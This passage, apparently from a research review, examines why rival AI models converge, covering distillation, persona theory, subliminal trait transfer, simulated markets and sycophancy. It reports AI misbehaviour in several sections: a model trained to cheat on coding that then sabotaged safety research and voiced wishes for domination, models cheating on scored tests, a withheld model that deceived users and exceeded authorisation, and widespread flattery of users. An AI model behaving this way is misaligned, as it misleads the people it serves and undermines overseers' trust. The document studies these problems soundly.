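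|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

To judge whether rival models are alike, this comparison is more useful than measuring how similar one model's answers are to each other. All three base models favoured the same image for doubt and for language, and closely related ones for hope. Their images for nostalgia had nothing in common. Pre-training therefore seems to give every model strong favourites, but not always the same ones.

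Time is an exception. The OLMo and Qwen base models favoured comparing time to a thief, but in the large collection of answers from finished assistants that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed, 90% of the metaphors for time were rivers. The prompts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that something after pre-training can lead models to favour the same metaphor. Fortier and colleagues found a similar shift within the Llama family. On some topics, the base model, their own retrained version and Meta's official assistant each preferred a different image. They suspect that a base model has several strong associations, and that the prompt or the example answers determine which one appears. For instance, when they gave the base models nature-themed examples, the answers shifted towards mist, seeds and fog.

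It is not clear what in the training text produces the favourites. A preliminary check found that an image's frequency in the text did not predict the result by itself. Parikh's census is consistent with this, since "serendipity" is rare in ordinary writing. The cause may be how often a word follows that kind of request, rather than how often it appears overall.

AI may also have written some of the text, since all three base models date from 2024 or later, when the web already contained a good deal of AI writing. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more assistant-like text in pre-training. If so, some of the similarity that seems to come from shared human writing could come from earlier assistants. A growing amount of AI text on the web could also make models steadily more alike, which an unchanging source could not. Repeating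 the experiment on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would show how much of the similarity predates the assistants.

### Why assistants resemble people

Assistants from every developer say they are glad to help and apologise when they make mistakes. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that such human-like behaviour is the default, not something each company had to work to produce.

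The argument starts from next-word prediction. To continue a novel or a forum thread well, a base model has to predict what the people in it would say, so it learns to simulate many characters. If a developer gives it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, it simulates the assistant as one more character. Post-training makes this character more knowledgeable and helpful, but according to Anthropic it stays within the range of characters the model could already simulate. Anthropic says it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

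If this is right, all developers' assistants have a human-like manner because they learned from human writing, and customers need not have selected for it. But a strict accountant and a flirtatious poet are both human-like, so learning from human writing does not explain why nine assistants from nine developers all preferred businesslike traits to playful ones. Developers must have chosen similar characters from the range in human writing, or later training must have pushed their models in the same direction.

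The persona theory may be more useful for explaining shared failures. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research and express a wish for world domination. According to the theory, the model learns that the assistant is a character who cheats, and such characters tend to have other bad qualities in human writing. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the other bad behaviour did not follow, because cheating on request no longer implies malice. Any developer whose training rewards cheating could therefore end up with much the same faults, because all developers' models start from text that links those faults. Anthropic also worries about fiction in which machines turn on people, as HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and every developer's training data contains some of this fiction.

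Anthropic is confident that this theory is an important part of the explanation for how assistants behave, but unsure how complete it is. It is also unsure whether the theory will still hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive, as it did throughout 2025. If heavy post-training moves models away from the characters in their base models, similarities that come from shared training text should fade, and any that remain will need another explanation.

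### What the published recipes share

Developers who publish their methods describe much the same training stages. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes training on example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023. DPO adjusts the model to raise the probability of the better answer in each ranked pair relative to the worse one. According to Fortier and colleagues, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 also use DPO, then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

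In 2024, DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 reasoning model, and Alibaba also used it for Qwen3, according to Alibaba's 2025 report on the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say much less about their newest models. Anthropic's descriptions of Claude, for example, have listed broad kinds of training data, including public web pages, purchased data, work by paid contractors and text that Anthropic generated itself. They do not include the amounts or name the suppliers. The leading companies also do not publish most of their example answers, instructions to graders or programs that score training tasks.

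These withheld details probably matter more than the name of the method. GRPO strengthens whatever behavior the scoring program rewards, so two developers who use it with different tasks can get quite different models. Shared methods are therefore a good explanation for traits that almost any version of the method would produce, such as occasional cheating on scored tasks.

Layout may be another such trait. In Fortier and colleagues' samples, models used more formatting, such as bold type, after reinforcement learning, though the ideas in their answers hardly changed. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that small downloadable models became more alike over time in their use of lists, while their vocabulary grew further apart. Post-training methods could have made the layout more similar without affecting the wording. But graders who like tidy answers would have the same effect, whatever method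 was used to train models on their rankings.

If developers share graders through outside firms, models with the same graders should be more alike than models with different ones. Outsiders cannot test this, because developers do not publish which graders worked on which models.

### What a student picks up from its teacher

A student model trains on its teacher's whole answers, so it can pick up the teacher's stock phrases along with its skill. A teacher can also pass on a trait that nobody could find in its answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that broke strict format rules and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this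 training.

The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. A student built on Alibaba's Qwen did not pick up the preference from the OpenAI model's numbers. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that a small adjustment that brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's also brings the rest of its behaviour closer, but only if both began with the same internal connections.

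Hidden transfer therefore poorly explains why rivals that train their own base models are alike. When the base models are separate, the student can learn only traits that are visible in the teacher's text, such as a stock phrase or a way of setting out a plan. Hidden transfer could matter among the thousands of models that hobbyists and companies have built on the same downloadable base.

A developer can also have a rival's model grade its own model's answers and use the grades as rewards. The developer's model never imitates the rival model's text, but it learns to produce answers that the rival model grades highly, so it could pick up that model's preferences.

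### Accusations, documents and an admission

That use of a rival as a grader is among the things of which Anthropic accused DeepSeek in February 2026. The breakdown by company was very uneven:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agent reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
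| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. These explanations would provide training data for a reasoning model even though the original reasoning was not available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

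Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched senior staff at Moonshot. It has a commercial interest in the accusation and has used it to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders cannot check the account records, but the claims are specific, and documents from China show that the practice is common.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training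 material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents.

DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total Anthropic reported, but about 14 times the number of examples in the university's first project. A small, well-chosen set of answers can be valuable, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much of a teacher's behaviour a student acquired.

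At a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials did not deny that distillation takes place. They defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The two sides disagree more about its importance. A US official said that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that Chinese teams distil American models, but not how much of a flagship model's ability came from distillation, because most of the examples concern research projects or smaller models.

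American companies have copied one another too. In April 2026, a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models* reports that Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this, then answered "Partly" when the lawyer took that as a yes. He was under cross-examination in his own lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company (*Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot*, 2026), so he had a reason to present the practice as normal. His answer about xAI is therefore much better evidence than his general remark about other companies.

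xAI reportedly distilled Claude as well. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* relays a report by The Information that this went on for months. After Anthropic withdrew xAI's official access in January, engineers are said to have continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service.

### Measuring distillation from the outside

Researchers have tried to detect distillation without access to developers' records. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two signs. The first was how closely a model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, structure and detail, scored from 1 to 5 by an AI judge. The second was how often they could get a model to falsely describe its identity, for example by claiming to be another company's product.

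Some of the similarity scores were as follows:

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier version | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Doubao-Pro (ByteDance) | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |

Qwen-Max was almost as close to GPT-4o as OpenAI's own earlier version of that model. It was also among the models most easily led to claim a false identity, along with DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus. Claude and Doubao almost never gave suspicious answers about their identity. Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and Doubao as exceptions.

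The similarity score responds to distillation. When Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on their test data, its score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after the first training pass to 4.22 after the third. But they trained and tested it on the same questions, so the result does not show how much a model would come to resemble its teacher on new ones.

A high score can also have other causes. If two developers both trained their models to give short introductions and numbered steps, the judge would rate their answers as similar. The result also depends on the measure. When the researchers counted shared pairs of words instead, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.220, barely above Doubao's 0.216 and Llama's 0.213, so the closeness between DeepSeek's answers and GPT-4o's was mostly not in the wording.

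False names seem to be stronger evidence of copying, because no customer wants an assistant that names the wrong company as its developer, but a model can also learn a false name by accident from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online. Lee and colleagues' results for base models make such accidental learning quite likely. The largest Llama 3.1 base model they tested claimed a false identity in about 29% of attempts, compared with 21% for a Qwen base model of similar size, yet the finished Llama assistant was the least similar to GPT-4o of all the models compared. The rates fell to 8% for the finished Llama assistant and zero for the Qwen one, so post-training removes much of this evidence, however the model learned the false name.

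Newer models give similar results. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 models and counted how often each directly named the wrong maker. MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74% and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 in 61%. When models named the wrong maker, it was usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The high rates for MiniMax and Moonshot fit Anthropic's accusation, but the next versions of Kimi and Qwen had lower rates, 11% for Kimi-K2.6 and 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Their developers may have stopped distilling, or may have trained the new models to give the right name. Krishna and Jain describe their results as correlational, and they relied on an AI judge for all the verdicts.

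The test can also miss distillation. Grok-4.1-fast scored close to zero, although Musk had said that xAI partly used OpenAI's models. He did not say which Grok models were involved, so this one may not have been. Still, a developer could pass the test by deleting every mention of a rival's name from its training text, even if it trained on the rest of the rival's output.

### Family trees made from answers

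*PhyloLM* compares models more systematically, adapting a method that geneticists use to compare populations by their mix of variants of each gene. It treats the opening of a text as a gene and a model's possible continuations as the variants. The researchers cut off lines of mathematics or code partway and had each model continue every line many times. They found that 128 openings with 32 continuations each gave a good balance between precision and computation. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because different models divide words into different pieces.

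For two models, the similarity is

*S* = Σ *P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ *P*₁² × Σ *P*₂²)

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of each model's answers that used a given continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all openings. The distance between the models is −log *S*.

Suppose the only opening is "time is a". Model A continues with "river" 80% of the time and "thief" 20%, while model B splits 60% to 40%. Their similarity is 0.94 and their distance 0.06. Model C continues with "river" only 10% of the time and "thief" 90%, so its similarity to A is 0.35 and its distance 1.05. A standard procedure then turns the distances between all the models into a tree in which close models, such as A and B, share a branch.

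The numbers don't show why A and B both prefer rivers, and the tree would be the same whatever the reason. One model might be a modified copy of the other, or might have been trained on its outputs. They could also have learned from the same web pages, or have separate developers who both liked rivers.

In practice, the method did not always separate descent from shared data. It sorted 111 downloadable models largely into their correct families, but it mixed OPT, Pythia and Falcon models together, although three separate organisations made them and none descends from another. The researchers attribute this to all three having been trained on some version of the Common Crawl web archive.

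Models can also resemble each other because they have similar abilities. The distances predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on standard tests, even for families that the researchers left out when fitting the prediction. The distances can therefore help estimate how good an unknown model is. Two models may also be close partly because they are equally good at mathematics, which every explanation of convergence would predict.

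The procedure always produces a tree, even when the real history is not one. If a developer trained a model on answers from both Claude and GPT, the model would have two parents on separate branches, but the tree could only place it near one of them or somewhere in between. Hidden instructions in commercial chat services also distort the measurements, so the trees are least reliable for the companies that are most secretive about their records.

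Determining whether models are alike through descent or became alike independently therefore requires evidence from outside the tree, such as dates, account records or the reuse of an arbitrary detail. Training the same base model with and without the suspected teacher's answers would give better evidence.

### Which developers copying could link

On present evidence, distillation could link Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek to Anthropic, and Alibaba to OpenAI. These links could explain some of the likeness between Chinese and American models, particularly in coding and agent work, which the Chinese companies allegedly wanted most. But a distilled model can still differ from the original. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to learn how to steer conversations away from topics that are censored in China. The Chinese models in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' survey were also the only ones that endorsed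 collectivism.

Patel and colleagues measured a fall in the distance between creative answers from different developers' models. Newcomers that distilled GPT or Claude could also account for some of that fall. Recalculating the averages without the models suspected of being distilled would show whether they do.

Of the six possible pairs among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the evidence of distillation covers two, xAI with OpenAI and xAI with Anthropic. There is no comparable evidence for the three pairs among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That does not prove these companies never train on one another's outputs. Any that did would have good reason to hide it, and all three take in some of the others' text from the web.

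However, the measured similarities do not match the known cases of copying. In the ranking of 144 personality traits, the two most similar models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose makers have no known distillation link. Grok leaned further towards creative traits than most of the others, and in Gray Swan's tests a later Grok model cheated about twelve times as often as Claude Fable 5.2. If distillation were the main reason the leading American assistants are alike, xAI's models should be among those most like the models they were distilled from. This is an imperfect test, because xAI may have distilled mainly for coding, or after it had built the Grok in the ranking.

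## Whether the market rewards the shared traits

Market selection can explain a shared trait only if models gain users, money or imitators because they have that trait. Rival models could share a habit for years even if no customer chose any of them for it.

### A market in miniature

The link is easiest to see in an artificial market. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues set up populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

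In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. An agent that is right with probability *p* earns 100 − 500 × (1 − *p*) per round on average, so it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. The starting agents were right 37% of the time, lost about 215 units a round and were on course to go bankrupt within five rounds. The other market had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token, or short piece of text, that they wrote. An agent had to keep to 100 tokens to break even, and the starting average was 309.

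In a third condition there was no money at all. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of random survivors. The averages over ten runs of each condition were as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
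| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Nobody told the agents the payment rules, and they had no memory and got no feedback, so none of them could have succeeded by planning ahead.

The random-removal condition is the baseline. Its accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, probably because the model that reworded the prompts tended to make them more elaborate, though with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. About half of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the market with fines might therefore have happened without selection. The rise in tokens in that market was not clearly different from the change in the baseline. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell even though the baseline trend, if real, would have raised it, so selection looks stronger there when compared with the baseline.

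Commercial models could become more alike in the same way. If several developers use AI to write or edit their training examples, the editing model's tendencies could shift all their products in the same direction. Someone without a baseline for comparison might attribute that shift to customer demand.

The collapse in accuracy is the more surprising result, because that market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Claude is much better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, so a charge that removed the written steps also lowered accuracy. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". Biologists call characteristics linked in this way correlated traits. A market can therefore spread a trait that no customer wants if it is linked to something customers pay for.

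Selection also made the agents more closely related. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. That never happened under random removal, which also replaced about two agents a round.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about companies that train models. All the agents ran on one model, so it cannot show whether separately trained models would become alike. A new agent received a successful prompt more or less whole, whereas a developer cannot normally obtain a rival's training data. Agents went bankrupt within a few rounds, while a developer with patient investors can lose money for years. The experiment more closely resembles a shop that tries several prompts for its customer-service bot and keeps whichever costs least. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose sums because they already knew that written working improves accuracy. Their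 experiment shows that a market can cause such a collapse, but not how often real markets do.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is a better test because researchers have measured both the trait and how people react to it. It is also directly relevant to Hendrycks's prediction that markets will favour AIs that only appear useful.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people either read a reply to an imagined quarrel or discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

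These numbers probably overstate the appeal of flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers told the comparison AI to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants were therefore comparing approval with disapproval, and few products on sale are that critical of their users.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging AI more often mentioned objective advice. The 45.4% who chose the neutral or challenging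 AI are a large market for a less agreeable rival.

The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it over time, and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The researchers scheduled a conversation every other day, so the study cannot show whether people would have come back unprompted.

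A November 2026 experiment, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, suggests that the appeal of flattery levels off. About 400 people each used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss politics or get comments on their emails. One version prioritized accuracy, one was the ordinary model, and two flattered users to different degrees. Under repeated pressure on factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the more flattering of the other two 8.7%.

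Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small advantage. Still, if customers behave this way, they penalize a developer for making a model much blunter than usual but don't reward one for making it more flattering. That kind of selection would hold every developer to a minimum level of agreeableness and let models differ freely above it.

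Customers might correct the market if they could recognise flattery. In Lo and Zhao's model, the spread of helpful AIs depends on that ability. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. This suggests they may have had trouble recognising flattery, though it is only a rough measure of how well they could judge.

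### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and had narrowed many candidates down to a handful. It ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare how they respond. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users preferred the answers of a flattering version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

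This is better evidence than a survey because it shows what people did with a product they already used, but it does not isolate the effect of flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. People might have come back because of those changes instead.

OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward in training. The company thinks this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the new model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the A/B tests and released it on 25 April.

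ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update. When one of them asked, as a joke, about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT found potential in the idea. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release, far too soon for many customers to have left, so complaints and embarrassment must have prompted the withdrawal. "What users want" is also an unreliable measure of fitness, since testers had favoured the update with their clicks within a few weeks of the loudest customers wanting it gone.

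The withdrawal did not remove the sycophancy, because OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In the simulated market, a trait also survived because it came with accuracy, but OpenAI knew about the sycophancy and chose to accept it to keep the other gains.

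In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Krishna and colleagues cite the company's own tests, in which sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and that competition had never been fiercer. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

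When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, a user movement called #keep4o began a campaign against the company. Its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Some users tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

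Despite the outcry over GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement notice that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, and the total includes everyone who used ChatGPT's default model without choosing it. Still, the figure suggests that devotion to GPT-4o was intense but rare. Most customers accepted a less flattering model or did not care enough to change the setting.

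OpenAI says that the protesters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got friendlier styles and controls for warmth. Demand can therefore shape the next generation of models through a company's own decision, even if no rival has first won over its unhappy customers.

According to OpenAI, those users wanted warmth and help with creative work, neither of which requires agreeing with mistakes. Warmth and false agreement may still be correlated. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that training a model to be warm also makes it more sycophantic. It also cites evidence that agreement and praise are separable inside a model, so engineers can adjust one without the other. If developers can also separate warmth from false agreement, customers could get the friendliness they like without the false agreement, and market pressure for warmth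 need not spread false agreement.

### How much pressure user choices apply

The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that A/B tests probably haven't shaped models much so far. Each test mostly gives a yes-or-no answer about whether to release an update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, which is very little guidance for a system as complicated as a language model.

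The argument holds for A/B tests but not for thumbs-up buttons. When ratings are used as a reward in training, each one can adjust the model slightly, and ChatGPT's users can supply an enormous number of them. This kind of training was probably the stronger influence in the GPT-4o episode, and it can shape a model even if the developer has no rivals.

### Did flattery rise with usage?

The best evidence suggests that sycophancy has fallen as the business has grown, when it should have increased if the market strongly rewarded it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* reports a test of 45 models in which the newest GPT, Claude and Qwen models no longer lean towards the answer a user presses for. ChatGPT meanwhile grew to 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Flattery may have helped to attract some of them, but developers evidently did not let it rise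 unchecked.

It is harder to say which developer's models flatter most. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark and the least on another. The first measures whether a model gives up a correct fact when a user objects, and the second measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophantic.

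Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, used a narrow definition. They asked 17 models whether some everyday choice was good or bad, kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, and then asked again after stating the opposite preference. Pooled by family, the share of verdicts that flipped was as follows:

| Family | Verdicts reversed |
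|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 11% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 12% |
| Gemma (Google, downloadable) | 30% |
| Qwen (Alibaba, downloadable) | 35% |
| Mistral (downloadable) | 40% |

Google's two model families differ widely, at 11% and 30%, so the kind of model seems to matter more than the company. The downloadable models here are mostly small and old. Individual models varied even more, from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral 7B.

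The study also makes a rare comparison between a trait and a kind of success, using scores that 12 of the models received on LMArena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Models with higher scores were less sycophantic. If flattery won votes, one would expect the opposite, but higher-scoring models are also better in many other ways, and a small model from 2023 would lose most votes however much it agreed with people. A fair test would compare models of equal ability that differ in how much they flatter. Votes are also a poor substitute for sales data because voting is free.

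In *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pushing for a particular answer. The models tended to give in, and when told to put accuracy first, they often became cold and dismissive. The scenarios exaggerate how often this happens, because the researchers wrote two versions of each and, when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one.

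Figures from ordinary use are lower. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to an extract that Willison (2026) quotes. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These higher rates do not show that demand is the cause. People may want agreement most on such subjects, but a model also has less to check its answers against.

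The evidence is consistent with developers having reduced sycophancy even though some customers reward it. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people engaged, as do Jiang, Li and colleagues. The A/B tests suggest that companies do have an incentive to keep it, but so far that incentive has not been strong enough to stop the decline.

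### Traits without sales figures

There is little evidence linking the other shared traits to commercial success. The studies of river metaphors, businesslike personas and shared wrong answers describe what models do, the launch dates of agent features show which companies followed others, and Gray Swan's figures show which models cheat. None of this evidence connects a trait found in several developers' models to later growth in usage, revenue or market share.

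Such data would have to separate changes in market share from changes in the models themselves, since both can alter the average behavior customers encounter. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and their models flatter users in 20% and 10% of conversations, for an average of 15%. A year later, the more flattering model has 60% of the market, which alone would raise the average to 16%. But both developers have also retrained their models and halved their rates, so the average is 8%.

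Here selection raised flattery by one point and redesign lowered it by eight. Someone who looked only at the models would wrongly conclude that flattery fell because customers disliked it, while someone who looked only at market share would think it was increasing. Separating the two effects would require companies to release usage figures for each version of a model. Even then, price, ability and being the default on people's phones could account for much of the growth in use.

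### Giving up sales

A developer that holds back a product it could sell seems to be acting against the market. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to what users had authorised. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o affair, to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

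A defender of market selection can answer that reputation and law are also part of the market. Few businesses want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. Lawsuits can also cost a company money, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five for wrongful death. On this view, OpenAI gave up some sales in October to protect more valuable sales later.

That may well be what happened, but calling it selection stretches the term. Customers never had the chance to reject GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI stopped it because it expected to lose customers, the market influenced the decision, but no variant lost ground to another. And if every commercial sacrifice counts as an investment in reputation, no company's decision could be evidence against the theory.

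The sacrifice may also have been small. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so the gap was perhaps a few weeks, and OpenAI's lost revenue is not public. A more convincing case would be a developer that kept a safeguard for years while losing customers to less careful rivals.

The reply about reputation could be tested against sales figures. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the reply is right, businesses that use agents for serious work should be switching from Grok 4.7 to GPT-6.2 Astra faster than differences in price and ability would explain.

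## How much convergence counts as evidence for selection

People who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether market selection made the models alike, because a trait can become more common in two ways. Models that have it can gain market share, or developers can add it to models that lacked it. In 1970 the evolutionary theorist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects.

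### The Price equation

In words, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance of fitness with the trait, plus the fitness-weighted change during transmission, each divided by mean fitness. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

For AI models, *z* could be how often a model flatters its users, and *z̄* the average across the market, with each model weighted by its share. Fitness, *w*, could be growth in users, so a model whose successor has twice as many users has a fitness of 2. Dividing by the mean, *w̄*, removes the growth of the overall market. The covariance is positive if models that flatter more tend to grow faster, and zero if flattery and growth are unrelated. Δ*z* is the change in *z* from a model to its successor, and E is an average over all the models.

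Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation's first term covers changes in how common things are, which defines selection, and the second term, called transmission, covers everything else. For AI, transmission therefore includes retraining, distillation, copying a rival and mistakes.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything. Critics have compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know that. For AI, the equation is useful because it specifies what researchers would have to measure.

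Hendrycks cites the equation to support his claim that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology, since none of its terms refer to genes or organisms. That is correct, but the equation also holds when the selection term is zero, so applying it to AI does not show that there is much selection in AI.

### Two routes to the same average

Suppose two models, A and B, score 0.8 and 0.2 on some trait and have half the market each. The average can then rise in either of these ways:

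| | Start | A gains customers | B changes its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's market share | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| A's score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B's score | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Market average | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gap between A and B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

When A gains customers, its fitness is 1.4 and B's is 0.6, with a mean of 1. The covariance is (0.5 × 1.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) − 0.50 = 0.12, and the transmission term is zero. When B changes its model instead, both have a fitness of 1, so the covariance is zero. The transmission term is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, because B has half the market and its model changes by 0.24.

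If two developers both survive, their models can become more alike only if at least one developer changes its model. When customers switch from one developer to the other, both models stay the same.

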